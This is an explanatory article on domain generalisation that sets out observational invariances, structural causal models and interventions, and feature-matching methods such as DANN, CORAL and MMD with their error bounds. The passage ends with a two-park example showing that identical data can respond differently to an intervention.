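# Why features matched across training domains can respond differently to interventions

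## What are domains, learned features and interventions?

In domain generalisation, a machine learning model learns from labelled data from several settings, called domains, and must then predict in a new setting that supplied no data. Many methods for this problem train a neural network so that its features, the quantities it computes internally from an input, have the same distribution in every training domain. Matching the distributions in the collected data does not determine what would happen to the label if someone changed a feature from outside. The same change could therefore affect the label differently in two domains whose feature distributions match.

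### Domains

A domain is a setting with its own data distribution. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026) defines domain d by the joint distribution P(X, Y | D = d), where X is an input such as an image, Y is its label and D is the domain.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, includes a standard example from pathology. The dataset has 455,954 small image patches cut from lymph-node slides of breast cancer patients in five hospitals. The label is whether the patch contains tumour, and the domain is the hospital. A model trains on patches from some of the hospitals and is tested on patches from another. The label means the same thing in every hospital, but hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Earlier work points to the stain as the main source of variation. A second dataset in the collection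 has photographs from 323 camera traps, with 182 animal species as labels. Its domains are the cameras, which differ in background, lighting and mix of animals.

### Encoder, features and head

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder h turns the input into a vector of numbers, Z = h(X), which researchers call the features or the representation. The head g turns Z into a prediction, usually a probability for each label. Ordinary training picks h and g to make the average loss over the K training domains small:

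(1/K) Σₖ E[ ℓ(g(h(X)), Y) | D = k ]

Here ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. The formula appears in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), and the procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The sum does not require Z to be similar across domains.

Unless corrected, features tend to carry traces of where the data came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large encoders pretrained for many uses. The medical centre was easier to predict from their features than the tissue source or the cancer type. Scanners and stains also leave traces. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested seven pathology foundation models on tissue images made with seven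 scanners and 13 staining protocols. Each test took a patch imaged under one condition and used only feature similarity to find the same spot of tissue among 256 candidates from another condition. The original encoders succeeded in 75 to 98% of cases across scanners and 56 to 83% across stains. Fine-tuning them to give matching patches more similar features raised these figures to over 99% and 88 to 93%, respectively. Part of the remaining gap for stains probably reflects real differences in the tissue, since the differently stained patches come from neighbouring slices and do not contain exactly the same cells.

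### Three kinds of observational invariance

"Invariant features" can mean at least three things. Each is an equality that must hold for every pair of training domains i and j.

- Marginal matching: P(Z | D = i) = P(Z | D = j). Patches drawn at random from either hospital have the same spread of features.
- Class-conditional matching: P(Z | Y = y, D = i) = P(Z | Y = y, D = j) for each label y. Tumour patches have the same spread of features in both hospitals, and so do healthy patches.
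- Predictor invariance: P(Y | Z = z, D = i) = P(Y | Z = z, D = j) for each value z. A given feature value goes with the same chance of tumour in both hospitals. Some methods ask only for equal means of Y given Z, which for a yes-or-no label amounts to the same.

All three are observational invariances, meaning that passively collected data are enough to check them. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) sort a range of training methods by which equality they enforce, and point out that the equalities often contradict one another.

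The conflict usually arises because label frequencies differ between domains. Suppose a binary feature Z equals 1 for 90% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones in both hospitals, so class-conditional matching holds exactly. Tumour appears in half of the patches in hospital A and a tenth of those in hospital B. Then Z = 1 for 55% of patches in A and 27% in B, so marginal matching fails. A patch with Z = 1 contains tumour with probability 0.45/0.55, about 82%, in A and 0.09/0.27, about 33%, in B, so predictor invariance also fails. Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and healthy patches in their training and test sets, which removes most of this difference, but data from camera traps and clinics are not balanced this way.

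Equal label frequencies settle the matter. By the product rule,

P(Z, Y | D) = P(Z | Y, D) · P(Y | D).

If both factors on the right are the same in every domain, so is the joint distribution on the left. Summing the joint distribution over Y gives P(Z | D), and dividing the joint by P(Z | D) gives P(Y | Z, D), so all three invariances hold. Marginal matching and predictor invariance together also make the joint distribution the same in every domain, because it is the product of P(Z | D) and P(Y | Z, D). With two labels, each of the other two pairs has the same result, with one exception. Class-conditional and marginal matching force label frequencies to be equal across domains unless Z carries no information about Y. Class-conditional matching and predictor invariance force them to be equal unless Z separates the labels perfectly. The most we can establish from data on Z and Y is that the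 whole joint distribution is the same in every domain, which is still a fact about the collected data.

### Structural causal models

To define a change, we need to describe how the data arise. A structural causal model does this with one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses this definition and treats the function and its noise distribution together as the variable's mechanism. Domains can then share some mechanisms and differ in others.

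Suppose a hospital sends lymph nodes from patients with a large primary tumour to a separate laboratory, which happens to stain darker. Let U = 1 if the primary tumour is large, Z = 1 if the stain is dark, and Y = 1 if the lymph node contains tumour. To keep things small, let Z be the whole of what the encoder extracts. One possible model is:

- U := 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0
- Z := U, except that the value flips with probability 0.1
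- Y := 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.6U, otherwise 0

The model can be drawn as the graph Z ← U → Y, where each arrow points from a cause to its effect. U is a confounder, a common cause of two variables, and in practice it is often unobserved. Wang and Veitch give a similar example from eye screening. The room light may stay on more often for patients with poor sight, which makes the brightness of a retinal photograph correlate with the disease even though neither causes the other.

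### Seeing and setting

In Judea Pearl's notation, the intervention do(Z = z) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the hospital example, this would mean staining every slide dark, whatever the patient's condition.

When it is only observed, the stain is a good predictor of tumour in the node. Of the slides with a dark stain, 90% come from patients with a large primary tumour, so the chance of tumour in the node is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%. Among pale slides it is 16%. Setting the stain to dark, written do(Z = 1), does not alter the patients. Half of them still have a large primary tumour, so the chance of tumour in the node is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%. It is also 40% under do(Z = 0).

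The two calculations differ in one place:

- seeing: P(Y | Z = z) = Σᵤ P(Y | z, u) · P(u | z)
- setting: P(Y | do(Z = z)) = Σᵤ P(Y | z, u) · P(u)

Observing z shifts the confounder's probabilities because it provides evidence about the confounder, but setting z does not. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) derives the same formula for inputs with a hidden common cause.

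A feature can also have an effect of its own that is smaller than its apparent effect. At a camera trap, let U be the wet season, Z dense undergrowth and Y the presence of a deer, with the same equations except that undergrowth adds 0.2 to the chance of a deer. Deer would appear in 84% of photographs with dense undergrowth and 16% of those without. Planting undergrowth would bring the figure to 60%, and clearing it would bring the figure to 40%.

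*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places these questions on a ladder, also from Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

### Reading a causal graph

A graph shows which independences its equations force on the data, whatever the numbers in them. The rule for reading them off is d-separation, and it works path by path, ignoring the direction of arrows when tracing a path. Three patterns matter:

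- In a chain A → B → C, A and C can be dependent. Holding B fixed blocks the path.
- In a fork A ← B → C, the same is true.
- In a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked to begin with. Holding B fixed, or anything that B affects, opens it.

If holding some variables fixed blocks every path between two others, those two are independent given the fixed variables. If a path is open, the two can be dependent, but they may still be independent because effects along different paths can cancel.

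When the domain D is included as a variable, the graph shows which invariances hold. In D → Y → Z, the hospital directly affects only how common tumours are, and tumours affect the feature. Holding Y fixed blocks the path from D to Z, so class-conditional matching holds. If Y is not held fixed, the path is open and marginal matching can fail, as it did with the 55% and the 27%. In D → Z → Y, holding Z fixed blocks the path from D to Y, so predictor invariance holds.

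In the stain example, hospitals may also differ in how dark they stain in general, which gives the graph D → Z ← U → Y. Z is then a collider, and holding it fixed opens the path from D to Y. A dark slide is weak evidence of a large primary tumour in a hospital that stains nearly everything dark, but strong evidence in one that reserves dark stain for patients with such tumours. The same feature value therefore goes with different chances of tumour in different hospitals, so predictor invariance fails even though the hospital doesn't influence the disease.

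An intervention on Z removes the arrows into Z. In Z ← U → Y, this removes the only path between stain and tumour, which is why the 64% and the 16% both became 40%.

### The label response and the model response

Changing a feature can mean changing something about a patient or changing a value inside the software. The label response, P(Y | do(Z = z), D), is the distribution of the true label in domain D when someone sets the feature to z. The model response is the prediction g gives after someone overwrites part of the feature vector inside the network and lets the rest of the computation run. A response is interventionally invariant if it is the same in every domain, and one response can be invariant when the other is not.

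Both kinds of intervention use the same do-notation, so they are easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues use it for overwriting a representation, where the outcome is the network's output. Janzing and colleagues avoid this confusion by using separate symbols for an object's true features and the inputs a program receives. They also stress that the program's output is not "a property of the external world". Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, write the outcome as Y and observe that class-conditional matching neither constrains the response to an intervention nor makes that response consistent across domains.

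Changing a feature in a model's input can change its prediction even when changing the same quantity in the world would not affect the outcome. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together in summer. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that a model of drownings will change its prediction when someone raises the sales figure in its input, although selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. They prove that the model's average response identifies the direct causes of the label under four conditions: there are no unobserved variables, the model reproduces P(Y | X) exactly, the data show every dependence in the causal graph, and no feature is an effect of the label.

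Medical images usually break the last condition, because disease affects how the image looks. If Y is the true state of the tissue, no edit to the image or to Z can change it, and the label response is P(Y | D), the tumour rate at that hospital. If Y is a pathologist's diagnosis from the image, an edit may well change it. Y must therefore be defined before the label response can be determined.

The intervention also needs a definition. A technician can darken a slide by leaving it in the dye longer or by sending it to the other laboratory, which may also use a different scanner. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that acting on one variable in the world may change other features too. By contrast, overwriting one coordinate in a network holds the others fixed. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen,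 Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows why the actions that count as do(Z = z) should be specified beforehand. If an experimenter accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the result fits the model's own definition, no result can refute the model, and every causal model that fits the observed data passes.

Both responses are useful to someone who deploys a classifier. A park manager who plans to clear undergrowth needs the label response, which can't be found by editing a feature inside the network. A hospital that is about to buy a new scanner needs to know whether the predictions will change, since the scanner doesn't affect who has cancer.

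A change that doesn't affect the diagnosis can greatly alter a network's output. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved for melanoma recognition on the European market. The investigators photographed 130 skin lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, before and after marking the skin with violet surgical ink. With the ink, specificity, the share of benign moles that the network classified correctly, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the ink out of the pictures reduced false alarms to 3. Because the investigators changed the skin rather than a feature vector, the experiment measured the response of the whole network, not just the head. They suspect that ink was common in the melanoma pictures used for training, which would make it the same sort of predictor as the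 dark stain.

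## What do matching methods make equal, and when does that help on a new domain?

Matching methods add a penalty to ordinary training. They keep the prediction loss and add a number that measures how far apart the feature distributions of different domains are:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · discrepancy

A larger weight λ gives closer matching but usually lowers accuracy on the training data. The methods differ in how they measure the discrepancy and whether they measure it over all inputs together or separately for each label.

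Most matching methods began in domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from one domain (the source) and unlabelled data from the domain where the model will run (the target). Researchers later used the same penalties for domain generalisation by applying them to pairs of training domains. No target data are available in that setting, so the penalties no longer involve the target domain.

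### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, measured the discrepancy with a second classifier. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has an encoder h, a head g and a domain classifier c, which predicts from Z whether an input came from the source or the target. The objective is

E(h, g, c) = L_label(h, g) − λ · [L_source(h, c) + L_target(h, c)]

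L_label is the average loss of the label predictions on source data. L_source and L_target are the average losses of the domain predictions in each domain. Training looks for a saddle point, at which h and g make E as small as possible while c makes it as large as possible. One training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of source and target inputs.
2. The head predicts the labels of the source inputs, and the domain classifier predicts the domain of all of them.
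3. The head and the domain classifier each change in the direction that reduces their own loss.
4. On the way back from the domain classifier to the encoder, a gradient reversal layer multiplies the training signal by −1. The encoder therefore changes in a direction that makes the labels easier to predict and the domain harder.

Training an encoder against a domain classifier leads to marginal matching. For a fixed encoder, the best possible domain classifier has a total loss of 2 log 2 − 2 JS, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P(Z | source) and P(Z | target). JS is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so an encoder that raises this loss to its maximum of 2 log 2 has made them equal. A real domain classifier has limited capacity, so its failure to tell the domains apart is weaker evidence that the distributions match.

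Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method on two interleaved half-moons of points, one for each label. The target was the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source points but misclassified some of the rotated ones. The DANN version classified both sets perfectly.

In CDANN, the class-conditional form from 2018, Ya Li and colleagues trained a separate domain classifier on the examples of each label, so the encoder has to make the domains indistinguishable among tumour patches and, separately, among healthy ones. At the optimum, this gives class-conditional matching. Other versions use one domain classifier and weight the examples. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) weights each example's domain loss by the frequency of its class and adds a penalty on the gradient of that loss. It applies the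 classifier to maps of the influential image regions instead of to Z.

All these versions need labels in every domain. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a similarly named method, CDAN, for target domains without labels. CDAN's domain classifier receives the features combined with the network's label predictions, so the quality of the matching depends on how accurate those predictions are.

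### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

A second classifier makes training harder to stabilise. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, avoided it by comparing covariance matrices directly:

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

Here d is the number of features, C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the features in the source and the target, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. They tested the penalty on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources (Amazon, a DSLR camera and a webcam). Average accuracy over the six source-target pairs was 72.1% with the penalty and 70.1% for the same network without it. When they trained on one of these pairs without the penalty, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times its size with the penalty.

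An encoder that sends every input to the same point has a CORAL loss of zero, as Sun and Saenko point out, so only the prediction loss keeps the features useful. Many differences between domains also don't affect the CORAL loss because it compares only second-order statistics, which *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) names as a limitation. For example, if a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one hospital and follows a standard normal distribution in another, its variance is 1 in both, so the loss is zero even though the distributions are very different. A constant shift between domains doesn't change the covariances either, which is why many later implementations also match the means. The loss is still used in its original form, for example in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026).

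Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is more general. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are:

MMD² = E[k(Z, Z′)] + E[k(W, W′)] − 2 E[k(Z, W)]

Z and Z′ are independent draws from one domain, and W and W′ from the other. The choice of kernel determines what becomes equal. With k(z, w) = zᵀw, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two means, so only the means have to match. With k(z, w) = (zᵀw)², it compares second moments, and Sun and Saenko describe CORAL as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, which scores similarity by distance, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. MMD with this kernel and DANN are therefore different ways to try to make the distributions identical. Computing MMD or CORAL separately for each label gives their class-conditional versions.

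### The error bound that motivated matching

The theoretical case for these methods goes back to Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who bounded the target error in work published between 2006 and 2010. Ganin and colleagues derived DANN directly from it. Write ε_S(g) and ε_T(g) for the error rates of a head g in the source and the target. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, the bound is

ε_T(g) ≤ ε_S(g) + δ + β

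The divergence δ is the largest difference between how often two heads disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target, taken over all pairs of heads under consideration. The last term, β, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single head can reach.

The proof takes three steps. Let g* be the head that reaches β.

1. In the target, g errs at most as often as g* errs plus as often as g and g* disagree.
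2. They disagree in the target at most δ more often than in the source.
3. In the source they disagree at most as often as one of them errs, which is at most ε_S(g) + ε_S(g*).

Adding these up gives the bound. Marginal matching makes δ zero, because whether two heads disagree depends only on Z. Ordinary training makes ε_S(g) small. The procedure does not control β, and estimating β requires target labels.

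The encoder itself can make β large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one-dimensional inputs. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A single rule, label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, is right in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones spreads the features evenly from 0 to 1 in both domains, so the marginals match perfectly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any answer a head gives for a feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1.

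Zhao and colleagues therefore proved a second upper bound, which replaces β with the average difference in P(Y = 1 | Z) between the two domains. That difference is zero under predictor invariance. So if the source error is small and predictor invariance holds on the target, marginal matching with the target is enough for a small target error.

Class-conditional matching has a simpler guarantee. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) considers two domains with the same label frequencies p_y. If, among examples with each label y, the probability of any event defined on the features differs by at most ρ_y between the domains, then the error rate of any fixed head differs by at most Σ p_y ρ_y. This bound is zero when class-conditional matching is exact.

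Each of these results compares a training domain with the new domain, but a domain generalisation method can only compare training domains with one another. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* that, without further assumptions, there is no theoretical reason to expect a feature distribution that is constant across training domains to help in a test domain.

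### Guarantees that assume a model of the data

Several groups have supplied such assumptions. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, suppose that each input mixes stable features X_c, which cause the label, with other features that depend on the domain. Their Proposition 1 applies when P(X_c | Y) is the same in every domain. Class-conditional matching then yields a classifier that generalises, and its representation adds nothing about the domain to what X_c already gives:

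H(D | X_c) = H(D | X_c, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. For the pathology data, the condition would require the hospitals to see the same kinds of tumour in the same proportions. It fails if one hospital receives mostly early cases, because the label "tumour" then covers different tissue there.

Their experiments suggest that meeting the condition is not enough in practice. They used an artificial dataset with two features. One has a simple linear relation to the label, which noise disturbs in 0% of cases in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 100% in the test domain. The other forms alternating bands, or slabs, and its relation to the label is the same everywhere. Its distribution is also similar across the training domains, as the proposition requires. Every method reached at least 94% accuracy in both training domains. These are the averages for the test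 domain over ten runs:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% |
| DANN | 53.0% |
| CDANN | 55.9% |
| MMD | 62.9% |
| Class-conditional MMD | 58.9% |
| CORAL | 63.1% |
| Class-conditional CORAL | 64.7% |
| Matching inputs with the same slab value | 77.8% |

The matching methods hardly differ from ERM, given standard deviations of up to 6.6 points. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simple. The encoder can then shift that feature so that its class-conditional distributions agree, after which the penalty no longer discourages using it. The method in the last row works better, but it can pair the inputs only if the stable feature's value is known.

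Chevalley and colleagues connect marginal matching to causality. In their graph, the domain D and the label Y both affect a set of hidden factors, such as the shape of an object or the style of a picture. The factors determine the input X, and the encoder computes Z from X. Nothing in the graph causes D, so setting the domain is the same as observing it:

P(Z | do(D = d)) = P(Z | D = d)

Marginal matching then means that the domain has no total causal effect on the features. This describes how changing the domain affects Z, whereas the label response and the model response both start from a change to Z. The result also depends on the graph, in which Y and D are independent, so it does not apply to hospitals with different tumour rates. A hidden common cause of the domain and the image, such as a region that determines both the hospital and the type of patient, would also break the equality.

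Chevalley and colleagues' training method compares two batches that mix the domains in randomly varying proportions, so each step needs one distance instead of one for every pair of domains. They tested it on simulated data with three factors, where Y is the label and D is the domain: G₁ = Y + noise, G₂ = 2Y + 2D + noise and G₃ = D + noise. At the highest penalty weight, a classifier trained on the features could identify the domain only at the chance rate of 50%, but label accuracy also fell to 54.2%. They attribute this drop to a strong correlation between Y and D, but the two are independent in their equations. G₁ has the same distribution in both domains and by itself predicts the label correctly about 69% of the time, so the strength of the penalty, or the difficulty of optimising under it, must explain much of the loss.

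*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest guarantee for domain generalisation by showing how many training domains are enough. In the paper's model, the two labels are equally common, and the input is a linear mixture of two groups of hidden features. Given the label, r invariant features follow the same Gaussian distribution in every domain. The other d_s features are spurious. They are also Gaussian, but their means and covariances change between domains, and each covariance includes a random part drawn separately for each domain. The guarantee assumes that every domain supplies unlimited data and that r is known.

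Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Split the training domains into separate groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of perpendicular directions in which the second moments of the data, given the label, agree across the domains. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat with the next group on the directions that are left, until only r remain.
4. Train a linear classifier on those.

The invariant directions match in every group, so every round keeps them. There are so many combinations of spurious features that one can match within a small group, but it is unlikely to match again in a fresh group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious directions, so the number of rounds, and therefore of domains, grows only with the logarithm of d_s. If each round halved them, 1,024 spurious dimensions would take about ten rounds and 2,048 about eleven. The chance of failure shrinks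 exponentially as d_s grows.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which one head is optimal in every domain. In the same model, both it and ERM can fail with as many as d_s training domains. For ERM, Chen and colleagues prove that linear classifiers above a certain training accuracy can be wrong at least half the time when the spurious means reverse.

The theorem does not cover CORAL as people use it, because CORAL doesn't require perpendicular directions, trains on the labels at the same time, and compares all domains at once. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains under the same assumptions but is too brittle to use elsewhere. The theorem evidently depends heavily on the random covariances, which make it very unlikely that a spurious feature looks invariant in one group of domains after another.

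### A matched feature that fails on the test domain

Coincidences of this kind are easy to construct. Mahajan and colleagues give an example with two measured inputs, x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α. The offset α depends only on the domain. The label is 1 when the stable feature x_c is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. All values are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Domain | α | x_c, label 0 | x_c, label 1 | x₁, label 0 | x₁, label 1 |
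|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

From the first training domain to the second, the stable feature falls by 1 within each label while the offset rises by 1. These changes cancel in x₁, so it satisfies class-conditional matching exactly. It also separates the labels perfectly in training, so predictor invariance holds too. If the labels are equally common in both domains, x₁ also satisfies marginal matching.

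A classifier trained on x₁ puts its threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two classes, and makes no errors in training. In the test domain the offset is 0. All inputs with label 0 still lie below the threshold and are classified correctly. Inputs with label 1 run from 0 to 2, and only the quarter above 1.5 are classified correctly. With equally common labels, accuracy is (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%. Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the training data equally well, but test accuracy falls from 75% with a threshold of 1 to 50% with a threshold of 2.

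The difference x₁ − x₂ is a better representation because it equals x_c and gives 100% accuracy in all three domains. However, its values for label 1 run from 1 to 3 in one training domain and from 0 to 2 in the other, so class-conditional matching fails. A method that strictly enforces matching would reject this feature and keep x₁.

Other conditions do distinguish the two. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that core factors determine the label, that core and non-core factors both shape the image, and that the mechanisms producing the image and the label are the same in every domain. A model is then optimal in a new domain if it meets three conditions: its prediction does not change when only non-core factors change, it minimises the training loss, and its training data include every core value that occurs in the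 new domain. In the example, a threshold on x₁ − x₂ meets all three, but a threshold on x₁ fails the first because changing α while holding x_c fixed can change the prediction. Checking the first condition directly requires inputs that share the same core factors, which matching methods do not use.

### Different label frequencies

Even when class-conditional matching extends to the new domain, different tumour rates can break predictor invariance, as in the earlier example of two hospitals. But such matching keeps the likelihood ratio, P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0), the same across domains. By Bayes' rule, the odds of tumour after seeing the feature value equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

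Suppose a feature is present in 80% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. When the feature is present, the probability of tumour is 0.80 in a hospital where half of all patches contain tumour, and 0.31 in one where a tenth do. A head trained in the first hospital still predicts 0.80 in the second.

The head's error rate stays at 20% in both hospitals, as expected when matching preserves the error rate within each label. But in the second hospital, calling every patch healthy would be wrong only 10% of the time. Someone who knows the local tumour rate can correct the head by replacing its starting odds, without changing the encoder.

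Marginal matching causes a different problem. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the head must predict tumour equally often in both, even though tumours are not equally common. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the total error:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · [d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z)]²

Here d_JS(Y) is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two domains' label distributions, and d_JS(Z) is the distance between their feature distributions. The distance is the square root of the divergence, measured in bits. For two labels, the bound holds whenever d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z). The proof bounds d_JS(Y) by the sum of three distances between distributions: from true to predicted labels in the source, from source predictions to target predictions, and from predicted to true labels in the target. The first and third are each at most the square root of the error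 rate in that domain. The second is at most d_JS(Z), because computing predictions from features can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

For tumour rates of 50% and 10% and perfectly matched features, the bound gives a total error, summed over the two hospitals, of at least 7.3%. A direct count raises this minimum to 40%. If the head predicts tumour for a share q of patches in both hospitals, its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| in one and |0.1 − q| in the other, and these add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always tight. With equal label frequencies it gives zero, although the total error in their one-dimensional example was 1.

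They trained DANN on four pairings of three sets of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. The decline is consistent with the theory about label frequencies, but the runs don't isolate their effect from other differences between the datasets. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that minimising source error while learning invariant representations is fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ. This argument applies to marginal matching, whereas class-conditional matching lets the overall feature distribution change with the label frequencies.

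### Which invariance suits which causal structure

Wang and Veitch explain when each equality is the right one to enforce. They consider a nuisance factor, such as the lighting in the retinal photographs, that affects the input but does not cause the label. A hidden confounder links the nuisance to the label, and only the confounder's distribution changes between domains. The ideal representation would stay the same for every input if someone set the nuisance to another value. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graph fit this description, and that the ideal representation satisfies a different equality in each:

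- Anti-causal: the label affects the input, as an eye disease affects a photograph of the retina. The ideal representation satisfies class-conditional matching.
- Confounded outcome: the input affects the label, and so does the confounder. For example, the text of a product review affects whether readers find it helpful, but cheerful people may both write differently and judge more kindly. The ideal representation satisfies marginal matching.
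- Confounded descendant: the input contains both causes and effects of the label, as a panel of medical tests does for a disease. The ideal representation satisfies predictor invariance.

The ideal representation satisfies the right equality, but so do many others, so enforcing it narrows the search without identifying the ideal one. Enforcing the wrong equality excludes the ideal representation and can make the features depend more on the nuisance. Image classification is often anti-causal, which favours CDANN over DANN. Wang and Veitch use this to explain why class-conditional methods consistently did better than marginal ones in earlier comparisons.

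Even the ideal representation does not always give good predictions in a new domain. For confounded descendants, the best head on top of it is optimal in every domain. In the anti-causal case, errors can grow only as far as the label frequencies change. DANN enforces marginal matching, which suits confounded outcomes. In that structure there is no guarantee without further assumptions, because the confounder can change the relation between the input and the label in any way from one domain to the next.

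### An invariant optimum with a reversed label

Invariance can also refer to a training objective, in the sense that the same solution is optimal in every domain. Zhou and colleagues examined this for maximal coding rate reduction, a method that spreads the features out overall while keeping those of each class compact. With features of length 1, it maximises

J = ½ log det(I + aM) − ½ Σ p_y log det(I + aM_y)

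M is the matrix of average products of the features over all data, M_y is the same matrix for label y, and a is a constant set by the coding precision.

They analysed a case with two equally common labels and two binary inputs. The input C always equals the label. The input S, which could be the background of a photograph, differs from the label with probability δ. One encoder uses only S and maps its two values to perpendicular unit vectors. For this encoder, J depends on δ only through δ(1 − δ), so it is the same at δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99. But a classifier trained on the encoder's output at δ = 0.01 has an error rate of 1% there and 99% at δ = 0.99. Marginal matching also holds between the two domains, because each vector occurs half the time in both.

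Zhou and colleagues then added an invariance requirement that a single linear transformation of the features, which they call a coding operator, must maximise J in every training domain. The encoder that uses only S meets this requirement. For every δ other than ½, the best operators are exactly those that keep the two vectors perpendicular, and they are still the best after the reversal. J measures how well the classes separate, regardless of which vector belongs to which label.

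Class-conditional distributions do change under the reversal, each by 0.98 in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a method can use this change only if the training domains differ in δ. If δ is 0.01 in all of them, S satisfies all three observational invariances.

However, with some noise in S, the encoder that uses C always scores slightly higher, and every exact optimum in this model predicts perfectly in the new domain. The encoders that fail there score arbitrarily close to the best, and the theory does not show whether training finds them. An experiment on photographs of birds suggests that training can find similar ones. Zhou and colleagues trained an encoder with the original objective, without the invariance requirement, on images in which 95% of waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of landbirds against land. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, it classified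 57% of the landbirds and 11% of the waterbirds correctly.

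## Can two domains have identical data and still respond differently to an intervention?

Two domains can have the same joint distribution of the feature and the label, so that all three observational invariances hold exactly, and still differ in how the label responds to an intervention. One hidden cause is enough to produce this difference.

### Two parks with the same data

Consider camera traps in two wildlife parks. Let U = 1 in the wet season, Z = 1 if the undergrowth is dense, and Y = 1 if the photograph shows a deer. The encoder extracts only Z. Both parks have the causal graph with arrows U → Z, U → Y and Z → Y. In both, the wet season lasts half the year, and the undergrowth is dense exactly when it is wet, so U is a fair coin and Z = U. The parks differ in what attracts the deer:

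- Park A: Y := Z, except that the value flips with probability 0.1. The deer come for cover.
- Park B: Y := U, except that the value flips with probability 0.1. The deer come with the rain, whatever the undergrowth is like.

An arrow in a causal graph permits an effect but does not require one, so both parks fit the graph. Because Z and U are always equal, both rules produce the same joint distribution:

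| | No deer (Y = 0) | Deer (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse undergrowth (Z = 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dense undergrowth (Z = 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

P(Z | D), P(Z | Y, D) and P(Y | Z, D) are therefore each the same in both parks. Any matching penalty computed from the true distributions is zero, and even unlimited data on Z and Y would not let us distinguish the parks.

Now suppose that rangers plant undergrowth so that it is dense all year, which is do(Z = 1). The chance of a deer becomes:

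- Park A: 0.9
- Park B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

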